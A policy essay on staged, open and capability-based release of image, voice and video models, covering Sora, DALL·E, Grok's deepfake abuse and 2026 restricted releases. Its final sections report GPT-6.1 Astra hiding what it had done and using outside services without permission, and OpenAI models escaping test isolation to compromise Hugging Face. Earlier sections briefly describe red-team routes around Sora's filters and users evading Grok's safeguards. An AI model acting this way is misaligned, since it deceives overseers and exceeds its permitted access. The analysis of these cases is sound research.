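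The red teamers found product-specific ways around the safeguards. Medical or science-fiction settings made it easier to get sexual videos until OpenAI added further protection. A tester could also pick the most worrying result from many attempts and use it as the starting point for something worse than any single prompt would have produced. Testers could also edit harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deceptive content. In response, OpenAI strengthened its filters and set stricter limits on uploads that included people.

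The artists, however, mostly wanted fewer restrictions. They said visible watermarks got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without them and kept provenance information in the metadata. They also wanted more freedom with sensitive themes than ChatGPT would allow. Both requests are reasonable for film-makers, but the early users did not include viewers, and someone who sees a clip on social media is more likely to notice a visible mark than to inspect metadata.

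OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024 to paying ChatGPT users aged 18 or over outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Most of them could not upload pictures or videos of people. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that only a small set of invited testers could make videos of humans. This slightly overstates the rule, because the system card limits uploads of real people but does not ban invented characters. OpenAI called the limited upload access a likeness pilot, excluded images of minors from it, and said it would admit more users as its protections against deepfakes improved.

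The system card contains more than the voice card does about what OpenAI learned from early users, including changes the company made as a result. But it appeared on the day of the launch, so outsiders again had no time to examine the findings before the public got the model.

### Looser image rules in 2025

OpenAI loosened its rules most when it put image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025. DALL·E's safeguards had aimed to prevent any image of a public figure. OpenAI now allowed users to depict adult public figures, under the same rules against sexual, violent and hateful material that applied to edits of ordinary people's photographs. Public figures could opt out. Willison described the policy as much more permissive than DALL·E's.

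OpenAI kept some firm limits. It blocked edits to uploaded photographs of children and realistic images of public figures who were minors. It also refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and called this a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the tool.

Jang described the change as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. The old rules blocked satire and education along with abuse, and they required OpenAI's staff to decide who was important enough to count as a public figure. They also led the model to refuse requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that these traits were offensive in themselves. Jang wrote that better technical controls now let the company be more precise.

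Those are good reasons to prefer a narrow rule if the filters behind it work. The opt-out is weaker because the person depicted has to know about the list and act before someone makes the image. OpenAI published its test results with the launch, but neither the addendum nor Jang's essay reports how many legitimate or abusive requests DALL·E's ban had blocked. OpenAI was in a good position to give these figures, since it had run DALL·E for nearly three years by then. Without them, the change looks more like a revised judgement about what matters than a response to new measurements.

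### Sora 2

OpenAI tightened its rules on real people again for Sora 2, which generates video with matching sound. It launched the model on 30 September 2025 by invitation, on a website and in a new iPhone app with a social feed. The company initially blocked all video uploads, image uploads showing a photorealistic person, and videos of public figures made from a written prompt, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

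Real people could appear in Sora 2 videos only through "cameos", a feature in which a person explicitly agrees to the use of their likeness and controls it. This reversed the rule that OpenAI had introduced for ChatGPT images six months earlier, which allowed public figures to be depicted unless they opted out.

OpenAI limited the first Sora to adults but opened Sora 2 to teenagers, with tighter filters, parental controls and limits on how others could use their likeness.

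The Sora 2 card reports tests on thousands of hostile prompts that red teamers helped collect. It refers to "our learnings from Sora 1" but does not report what the likeness pilot found, including how many people took part, how often they tried to misuse someone's face, and what persuaded OpenAI to build a consent system. The pilot was meant to answer those questions. The card came out at the start of the invitation period, so it also can't show what OpenAI learned from invited users. OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026.

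### Whether evidence or a schedule sets the pace

A sceptic can accept the argument for iterative deployment and still doubt that companies practise it. If managers have already decided when everyone will get a feature, the findings from a small trial may change some filters but will hardly ever stop the release.

OpenAI's statement of 25 June 2024 about the voice mode gives some support to this suspicion. Before any alpha user had tried the feature, the company said it would start with a small group and "expand based on what we learn", but it was already planning to give all Plus users access in the autumn (9to5Google, 2024). DALL·E 2's history is similar. In May 2022, while OpenAI was still admitting 1,000 people a week, The Decoder already expected a larger rollout that summer. The million invitations followed in July, along with the first paid credits.

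A target date doesn't prove that evidence was irrelevant, since a company can miss it. OpenAI did postpone the voice alpha, and it said that the exact timing of the later steps depended on meeting its bar for safety and reliability, but it did not publish that bar. The other releases had no published bar either. OpenAI expanded access to DALL·E 2 after fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images were flagged, and nobody outside the company knows whether 0.5% would have stopped it. Announcing a threshold in advance would address most of the sceptic's complaint, and Brundage's too, because it would commit the company to waiting if misuse reached that level.

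Without thresholds, the best available test is whether the trials' findings ever made OpenAI more restrictive. Findings from the GPT-4 image trial and Sora's red teaming did, and concern about the model's refusals delayed the voice mode. The trials therefore changed what OpenAI released and sometimes delayed a release by weeks. None of these cases shows a trial leading OpenAI to abandon a planned release or hold it back for a year.

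The evidence from a trial is also biased, because it comes from complaints by the people who use the model, and they mostly want fewer restrictions. Artists dislike watermarks, for example, and DALL·E's users missed editing family photos. A person whose face appears in a fake may have no account and may never learn that the fake exists. A company could correct for this by asking victim-support groups, schools and banks before each step what misuse they are seeing, and by publishing the answers beside its own misuse figures.

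OpenAI's recent practice suggests that it learns from use but publishes little of what it learns. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI warned that the new model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes. Its earlier tests had checked whether an image matched a category of forbidden content. After studying how harm occurs in its live products, the company rebuilt the tests around harmful results. Iterative deployment is meant to produce this kind of correction. The card does not specify which harms OpenAI saw, or how often.

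## The case for fast or open release

When OpenAI released DALL·E 2, GPT-4o's voice mode and Sora in stages, it alone decided who could use each model, what counted as misuse and when to expand access. Advocates of fast or open release object to this control and to the delays. Some want companies to offer image, voice and video models to everyone as soon as they work. Others want open weights, so that no company can restrict or withdraw a model after publishing it. Open weights are riskier, because a company can at least shut down a hosted service. Both groups believe that restrictions greatly limit honest users while doing little to stop abusers.

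### What restricted access costs

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open release spreads the power to decide what models may produce. (Foundation models are large models that other people adapt to many uses.) The developer of a closed model makes that decision alone. If most people make pictures and speech with a few such models, their developers' decisions start to matter as much as a social media platform's rules. OpenAI, for example, banned depictions of public figures in DALL·E 2, allowed them in GPT-4o, and required the person's consent in Sora 2. Nobody outside the company could overrule these decisions. With open weights, another developer can choose different rules.

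There is also an economic argument for open release. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 text models would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices of February 2024. A small company that can't afford that can still adapt published weights and compete with larger firms, though it depends on developers that can afford to train new models to publish them. The researchers conceded that open weights do little about the concentrated market for chips, and that the economic benefits were largely undocumented.

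For users, the main benefit is control. An illustrator can fine-tune an open image model, or train it further on a small set of examples, so that it draws in their own style. A hospital can run a voice model on its own computers without sending patients' recordings to a company. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves can keep the same version for as long as they like, which matters to a patient who speaks through a cloned voice. Film-makers who relied on Sora lost it when OpenAI closed the product in April 2026, which can't happen with a downloaded model.

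Open release also lets outsiders find and repair faults. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), who criticize careless open release, give a good example in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. The first Stable Diffusion models were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. In December 2023 an outside researcher reported that the collection contained child sexual abuse material, and its maintainers issued a cleaned version in August 2024. Outsiders can't inspect a company's private training data in this way. However, the example supports open data more than open weights, and people still use models trained on the original collection, which the repair did not fix.

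Finally, advocates argue that fakes are older than these models and that the person who makes one is to blame. Executives of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, spread the blame for pornographic deepfakes more widely, writing that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted the line while criticising the company for hosting tools to make sexual deepfakes of celebrities. The argument about blame is fairly strong for a general image model, which has many honest uses, but much weaker for a model tuned to make nude images of one actress. Even when the user is plainly guilty, the developer may have been able to prevent the abuse easily.

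### Marginal risk, worked through twice

Whether a release adds anything to what Photoshop users could already do is a question about evidence. Kapoor and colleagues proposed answering it separately for each kind of misuse, in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models, and with which tools.
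3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The people who make synthetic sexual images are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know as well as celebrities. They already had Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Social media platforms could remove such images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms.

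Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models was considerable. Someone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and even a beginner could then use it to produce new images of them. A closed developer can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily remove its safeguards. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, though Kapoor and colleagues thought that websites could at least remove the specially tuned versions.

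Kapoor and colleagues reached a different answer on political disinformation, where they reviewed a 2023 paper by Musser. The threat was that propagandists could produce content cheaply, and Musser had shown that language models cut the cost of writing. But Chinese and Russian operations were already producing propaganda in bulk, and social media companies had defences such as looking for suspicious account behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues replied that Musser had not shown that propagandists needed more content, that the content worked, or that open models helped it past those defences. Maintaining fake accounts and evading moderation probably costs far more than writing the posts. So the paper did not demonstrate a marginal risk, though there may still be one.

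Musser's paper was about text. A fake recording might persuade people whom a fake article would not, but the propagandist would still need to get it to them. A sexual image can hurt its victim even if hardly anyone sees it, and making it used to be the hard part. The same image model could therefore add little to the risk of propaganda but greatly increase the risk to a teenager whose classmates have her photograph.

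Supporters of open models sometimes overlook this distinction. Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* summarised the paper as showing "insufficient evidence" to characterise the marginal risk of models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. That is fair for most of the seven misuses that Kapoor and colleagues examined, but not for sexual images. Some of the same researchers had made the distinction more clearly in AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, where they said that the evidence on biological and cyber risks was overstated but that open models had already caused harm through sexual imagery.

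### The choice of baseline

How much risk a new model adds also depends on what it is compared with. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics identified the models behind popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the same picture "but topless". Seven of the top nine models complied, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026). An open editor that complies adds a serious risk compared with those two.

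A new open image editor adds much less risk when compared with the tools already available. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, audited face-swapping apps, which put one person's face on another's body. They found that 109 of the 155 apps they tested could make non-consensual nudes, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). A developer about to publish another open image editor could point to these apps, and to the seven models that complied, and argue that its own marginal risk is close to zero.

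If every developer reasons this way, total risk can keep rising while each release looks harmless. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and adds that companies share no common baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would partly avoid this problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open models with existing tools but observes that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

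Kapoor and colleagues didn't present their procedure as a rule for deciding releases. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk, and it can't cover misuses that nobody has thought of yet. Some of them worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with a stake in open models, which makes their finding against open image models more persuasive than their doubts about other risks.

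### Who can use published weights

Solaiman and colleagues argue that access to a published model depends on three further things: resources, chiefly computing hardware; technical usability, meaning how much skill a person needs to run or adapt the model; and utility, meaning whether the model does something the person needs, in a language and medium they can use. For example, an openly licensed voice model that doesn't support Swahili is useless to a health worker who needs Swahili. Advocates of open release often write as if publishing a model were enough to give everyone access.

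Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, while the largest open text models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, need far more powerful hardware. Publishing an image model's weights therefore comes closer to letting everyone use it, including both artists and abusers. People can also customize such a model cheaply with an adapter, a small file that changes the model's output without full retraining.

Websites remove most of the remaining difficulty of using open models. Hugging Face's "Spaces" let visitors run a model in a browser, without installing anything or needing a powerful computer. AI Forensics set up its own Spaces for an investigation and found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. These figures cover only image-editing tools on one website, not all uses of open models.

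The same dependence on websites makes it possible to intervene after release. Hugging Face can stop running a tool that digitally undresses people, even though it can't recall files already on people's laptops. In August 2026 AI Forensics reported a prototype that automatically tests Hugging Face Spaces and flags those able to make such images. The US telecommunications agency NTIA made a related point in 2024, that the risk from harmful content depends partly on how well platforms prevent its spread.

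### The study of open video models

In the best-documented reply to the case for open release, Kamachee and colleagues argue that choices by a few developers made sexual deepfake videos much easier to produce, and that different choices would have reduced the harm.

They began with ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They counted search results for each family's name in three sexual and three general Reddit forums, on Civitai (a website for sharing image and video models), and in an archive of Civitai models. If a family's share of the sexual results exceeded its share of the ordinary ones, they treated it as disproportionately used for sexual content.

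Two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, together made up about 86% of the results in the sexual forums, against about 40% in the general forums. On Civitai and the archive, Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual models and 41% of the others. It also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but this mostly reflects its general popularity, since it accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos there. The researchers also classed HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately represented in sexual content, though each exceeded its ordinary share on only one measure.

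The counts are also an indirect measure of abuse. Looking for real non-consensual videos would have been legally and ethically risky, so the researchers used sexual content in general as a proxy. Some of that content is consensual or shows invented people. They searched only English-language sites that display counts, which leaves out private groups. The study gives good evidence about which open models people choose for sexual video, but it can't show how many people were victims.

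Kamachee and colleagues then read the ten families' technical reports and licences, and wrote to the developers, to find out what they had done to prevent this.

| Measure | Families with any disclosure | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sexual content from training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence for Wan; an email about CogVideoX with no details |
| Training the model to resist sexual uses, or to resist tampering | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
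| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 of 10 | Red teaming for Cosmos; the same email about CogVideoX |
| Staged deployment | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Mentioning non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence | 5 of 10 | From one sentence to two sections |

The most common measure was a licence term, which is also the easiest to ignore. But developers may have used safeguards they didn't disclose. Stability AI says that between April 2024 and April 2025 it tested all its generative models for the ability to make child abuse imagery. Yet Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of such tests for its Stable Virtual Camera, which the company's researchers described in a March 2025 paper.

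### Whether filtering and staging would have helped

Because so little is disclosed about video models, Kamachee and colleagues looked for evidence on filtering in three generations of Stable Diffusion image models. Stability AI trained version 1 on web images that included pornography, then filtered adult content out of the data for version 2. It appears to have trained its next model, SDXL, on sexual content again. On Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 sexual models built on version 1, 186 built on version 2, and 19,015 built on SDXL.

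The fall in the number of sexual models overstates the effect of filtering, because people largely avoided version 2 for other purposes too. The researchers' ratios imply that non-sexual models fell from roughly 76,000 for version 1 to under 1,000 for version 2. A fairer measure is the number of sexual models for every 100 others, which fell from 49 to 20, then rose to 69. That still suggests filtering helped, although the researchers acknowledge that changes in design or in users' tastes may have contributed.

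Both sides can cite this episode. Some users said on Reddit that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, which suggests that filtering worked. But those users still had version 1, which Stability AI could not take back, and the company lost users. Filtering can also be too weak to matter. Alibaba reported filtering Wan's training data, but Wan still became a favourite for making sexual videos.

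Developers can add protection after training by making a model "unlearn" sexual content. Most such methods fail when someone fine-tunes the model again. Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, which would deter a casual user more than a determined one.

Kamachee and colleagues also propose staging, in which a developer opens a model gradually. The developer would first run a beta test, or let customers fine-tune the model through an API, and watch what people tried to make. It could then remove abilities that people abused before publishing the weights. There is less evidence for staging than for filtering, because none of the developers of the ten model families reported doing it, which left nothing to compare. Stability AI did run a beta test of the first Stable Diffusion, but reportedly without red teaming for non-consensual sexual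 images, and a test is of little use against a harm that nobody looks for. Kamachee and colleagues concede that staging may burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

Advocates of open release can reply that Wan is already out, so safer successors will change nothing. Kamachee and colleagues counter that pirated films also remain available to anyone determined to find them, yet one review of the research concluded that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so a few extra obstacles could stop many of them. The comparison is plausible, but the piracy research doesn't show how much such obstacles would reduce deepfakes.

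The two sides disagree less than the labels "open" and "closed" suggest. Kamachee and colleagues don't call for a ban on open weights, and they say open models spread power and help safety research. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open text models, co-wrote both their paper and the paper on marginal risk. Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either, as the mass misuse of Grok's image editor showed.

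### Stability AI's safeguards and the problem of recall

Stability AI described its precautions in a transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025. It filtered sexual content from its training data, compared part of that data with lists of known child abuse images, and found no matches. Before release, it used red teaming and further training to remove harmful abilities. A British police unit tested Stable Diffusion 3 and could not make it produce child abuse imagery.

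Customers who use Stability AI's models through its API face more controls. The company filters their prompts, checks the images they upload and has people review flagged material. It sent 13 reports to the US centre that collects reports of child abuse imagery. That number covers only what the company detected on its own service, not what people do with downloaded copies. The company also adds provenance marks to media made through the API, but admits it has not done so for its openly released models.

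Kapoor and colleagues, several of whom work for open developers, accept that release is irreversible and expect people to keep misusing existing image models even if future ones are safer. They propose acting against the specially tuned versions and the websites that spread them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* shows how hard this can be. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

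*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible. For image and video models, that should include fine-tuning the model as an abuser would and then testing it again. Stability AI's public summary mentions no such test, and Kamachee and colleagues found none reported for any of the ten video model families.

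## The case for judging by capability and use instead of medium

Supporters and critics of open weights mostly argue about image and video models as a group. A fourth view holds that this grouping makes little sense and that developers should stage the release of dangerous abilities in any medium. Its supporters argue that most generated pictures harm nobody, as the low rate of flagged images among DALL·E 2's early users suggests, while a model that produces only text and code may help someone break into a hospital's network.

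That ability may be broad, like finding unknown flaws in software, or it may be a single function, like editing a stranger's photograph. Restricting a single function leaves an image model's other functions available. For example, a developer could let anyone generate a watercolour of a harbour on the first day while keeping uploads of photographs of people disabled.

OpenAI's assessment of Sora supports this view. Before launching the video generator in December 2024, the company checked it for the four kinds of severe risk it then tracked. It reported no evidence of significant risk in three of them: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and the model acting autonomously. OpenAI explained that those risks come with models that work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, and that Sora only made videos. The fourth, persuasion,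 was a possible risk, through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access).

The use of a video can also determine whether it is harmful. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which a film-maker could use legitimately and a propagandist could post as footage of a real event. Testing the model cannot distinguish these uses, and the developer rarely sees the caption added later. Developers can more easily control the model's functions, such as animating an uploaded image. For Sora, OpenAI set stricter filters on uploaded images than on typed prompts, and it refused to animate realistic pictures of children.

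### Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In the beta version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. The company had said it would not release any model above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under that rule, OpenAI could in principle have withheld a voice or video model for being too persuasive.

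The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It keeps another list of areas for further research, such as nuclear threats and models that deliberately underperform in tests, but persuasion is not on that list either. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

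1. There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

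OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse, which includes detecting influence operations. It also supports industry standards and state laws on provenance.

Sexual deepfakes and voice fraud fall far short of the third criterion. A fake nude can devastate the person it shows, and nobody can fully undo it, but it does not injure thousands of people at once. For voice fraud to cause $200 billion of damage, 20 million people would have to lose $10,000 each. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover lesser harms. That is a sensible way to plan for catastrophes, but it means the company's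 main capability-based policy leaves out nearly everything people fear from image, voice and video models.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi was "definitely not okay with" the removal of the persuasion category. Thezvi thought that tracking persuasion had been one of the first version's merits, missing from similar policies at other companies, and objected to defending only against threats that one can describe in detail. Restoring the category would still leave a large gap, because some harms, such as a nude image of a classmate, don't involve persuading anyone. Even when OpenAI tracked persuasion, it dealt with sexual imagery in a separate part of the Sora card.

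Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI started rewriting the framework in August 2026. The stated reasons concerned cybersecurity, not media. On 1 September, the company was still linking to its April 2025 announcement. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) placed deepfakes under "AI resilience in a changing world", alongside education and the workforce, rather than under frontier model safety.

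OpenAI's framework sets a threshold in advance, which the company's image and voice releases lacked. A model reaches the "High" level for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The framework has no similar threshold for likeness, but the company could write one based on whether a beginner with one photograph can make a convincing nude of the person in it.

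### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2026, companies restricted several of their strongest models for reasons unrelated to pictures or sound. The first was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, the company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the company now restricted the dangerous ability by request instead of by customer. The forum post *Proposal* recommends Glasswing, with small changes, as a standard for other releases, partly because Glasswing gave the public advance warning of the new hacking abilities.

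OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 later that month because the US government asked it to. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that a small group of partners got access first. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". President Donald Trump had just signed an executive order asking some AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It expected to release the model more widely within weeks, and by September it had launched a successor, GPT-6 Astra.

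The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* reports that Anthropic also pulled its Fable release in response to the government, and warns that officials could use such power to shape how models describe the world. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is now publicly available. Judging models by capability does not remove this danger, because someone must still decide which capabilities count as dangerous.

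GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still launched it in September, with stronger safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

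OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, added that the model hid what it had or had not done and used outside services without permission. Gangwar described the planned October launch as cancelled, while Beaumont called it delayed. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

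Vetting customers would not have solved that problem, since a trustworthy customer can't make a deceptive model honest. Staged release also does not protect against harm that occurs before release. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

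Two days after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Trusted cyber defenders got access first. Paid API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were to follow, with no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, 2026). Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). By December, the public could use Gemini 4 models.

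An earlier Google release separates capability from medium most clearly. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version tuned to find and fix security flaws, to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that the model it was built on, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was already generally available. Google had not published its criteria for choosing partners or a date for general release, so outsiders could not check this decision any better than OpenAI's decisions about Sora.

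### When staging is worth the trouble

Restricting every new model would have significant drawbacks, so developers need a way to choose which ones to restrict. The forum post *Staged release* proposes looking at the size of the jump in capability and the quality of the other safeguards. It also notes that the term "staged release" has become vaguer since GPT-2, and can now mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting a few users first, or switching off functions such as fine-tuning.

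The author doubted that any of these matters much when a model is only slightly better than those already available. Staging also adds little if a developer tests well for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, makes its safeguards hard to evade and monitors use. But the author thought no laboratory did all of this well, and expected staging to become more important once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. One commenter agreed about small improvements but said staging is also meant to stop companies from publishing a powerful model's weights immediately.

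The first condition needs adjusting for image models. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini already offered it, so the technical jump looked modest. The jump also looked modest for Grok's image editor, since a Telegram bot was already undressing women in photographs by 2020. But xAI put this ability into a popular chatbot, where people could use it without special skill or software. For likeness abuse, a developer should therefore measure the jump by how many more people could cause harm and how easily they could do it, as well as by how good the pictures are.

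The second condition, weak safeguards, is easier to apply. OpenAI tested Sora's filters on about 200 examples of prohibited nudity and suggestive content, and the filters stopped 97.6% of them. If real attempts resembled the test, 100,000 attempts would still produce about 2,400 prohibited videos. Even a service with strong filters therefore has good reason to limit its riskiest functions at first.

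The post's advice also applies to media models. The author suggests launching powerful models without fine-tuning or advanced scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Another option is to give fuller access only to trusted users, or to few enough people that the developer can watch them closely. For an image or voice model, the equivalent is to prevent users from uploading real people's photographs or voice samples, as OpenAI did for most Sora users.

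### What the medium still predicts

A model's medium still gives some indication of who is likely to get hurt and what would protect them. A hacking tool mostly threatens organisations and the people who depend on them, while an image editor or voice cloner threatens an identifiable person, often someone the abuser knows.

The defences differ even more. A company that finds a flaw in its software can repair it for all its customers. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access to advanced models for the same reason. A limited preview of a cyber model can therefore leave everyone safer when it ends.

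Some institutions can prepare for synthetic media, as a bank does when it stops accepting voices as proof of identity. But a teenager whose photographs are online has no comparable weakness to fix, and early access to an image editor would not help her. For sexual deepfakes, a preview protects people mainly by keeping the tool away from abusers. Most of that protection disappears when the preview ends, unless the developer has used the time to build better safeguards.

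Medium is also a useful rough rule because a developer knows it before running any tests. Capability tests can miss things, and OpenAI's framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get a model to do. But a rule covering all images also delays cartoons and landscapes. A rule covering realistic media of real people would protect nearly all the same victims while delaying far less harmless work.

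The capability-based view is most convincing for harms that are severe but rare. A developer can't wait for biological attacks to happen before deciding that a model is dangerous, so it needs thresholds and tests before release. Likeness abuse usually harms one person at a time but happens often, so a developer can measure it during a limited release and stop the release if the rate is too high. A developer that uses only thresholds and pre-release tests will overlook these victims, because no single case comes near a threshold. But with a limited release, the developer learns the rate only after some people have been harmed.

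## How much harm comes from synthetic images and voices of real people

Supporters of longer delays say image and voice models have more potential for misuse than text models. One way to test this is to count the people depicted or imitated without consent, but hardly any published figures do that. Researchers usually count the pictures a model produced, hotlines count the illegal files they find, and consumer agencies add up the money people report losing.

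The largest count is for Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X around New Year 2026. Outsiders could count them because Grok's X account posts its images publicly.

### How Grok's image editor reached the public

The fullest timeline of Grok's image features is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which examines the two companies under Canada's privacy law for businesses. Grok began making images in August 2024 with another company's model, which xAI replaced with its own in December. In March 2025, xAI let people request images by tagging the @Grok account in a post on X, and about a month later it let them request edits to existing images the same way. Grok Imagine, a new model released in July, was better at keeping a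 person's face recognisable after an edit. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted or appeared in.

xAI therefore released the ability in steps, but the checks between them were weak. Its privacy assessment covered Grok in general and did not examine the @Grok account separately. xAI argued that the account only gave people another way to reach existing functions. The Canadian office disagreed, because anyone who can see a public thread can also see what @Grok posts there, while pictures made in Grok's own app stay private until the user shares them. xAI had also rated the occasional sexual deepfake as a low risk and had not considered that large numbers of people might make them.

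The companies told the office that some users began evading the safeguards within days of the button's launch, and that the companies started investigating on 28 December. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

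The new button alone doesn't explain the 14-fold rise, because people had the button for about a week of that earlier period and had been able to request edits since the spring. Musk's post showed a huge audience what the tool could do, and every picture Grok posted in a public thread showed more people. A developer who tested only the model's abilities would have missed much of this risk.

On 8 January (some reports say 9 January), xAI limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. The companies say that they also blocked that account from making sexualised images of identifiable people, and that on 14 January they extended the block to Grok's other services, including its own app and website. Conger and colleagues reported a week later that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

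The restrictions reduced the share of revealing images that Grok posted on X. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 images that @Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics reported in an update that the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, so most of the fall probably came from the first set of restrictions. The group also found that Grok's own website and app would make far more explicit images than the account on X.

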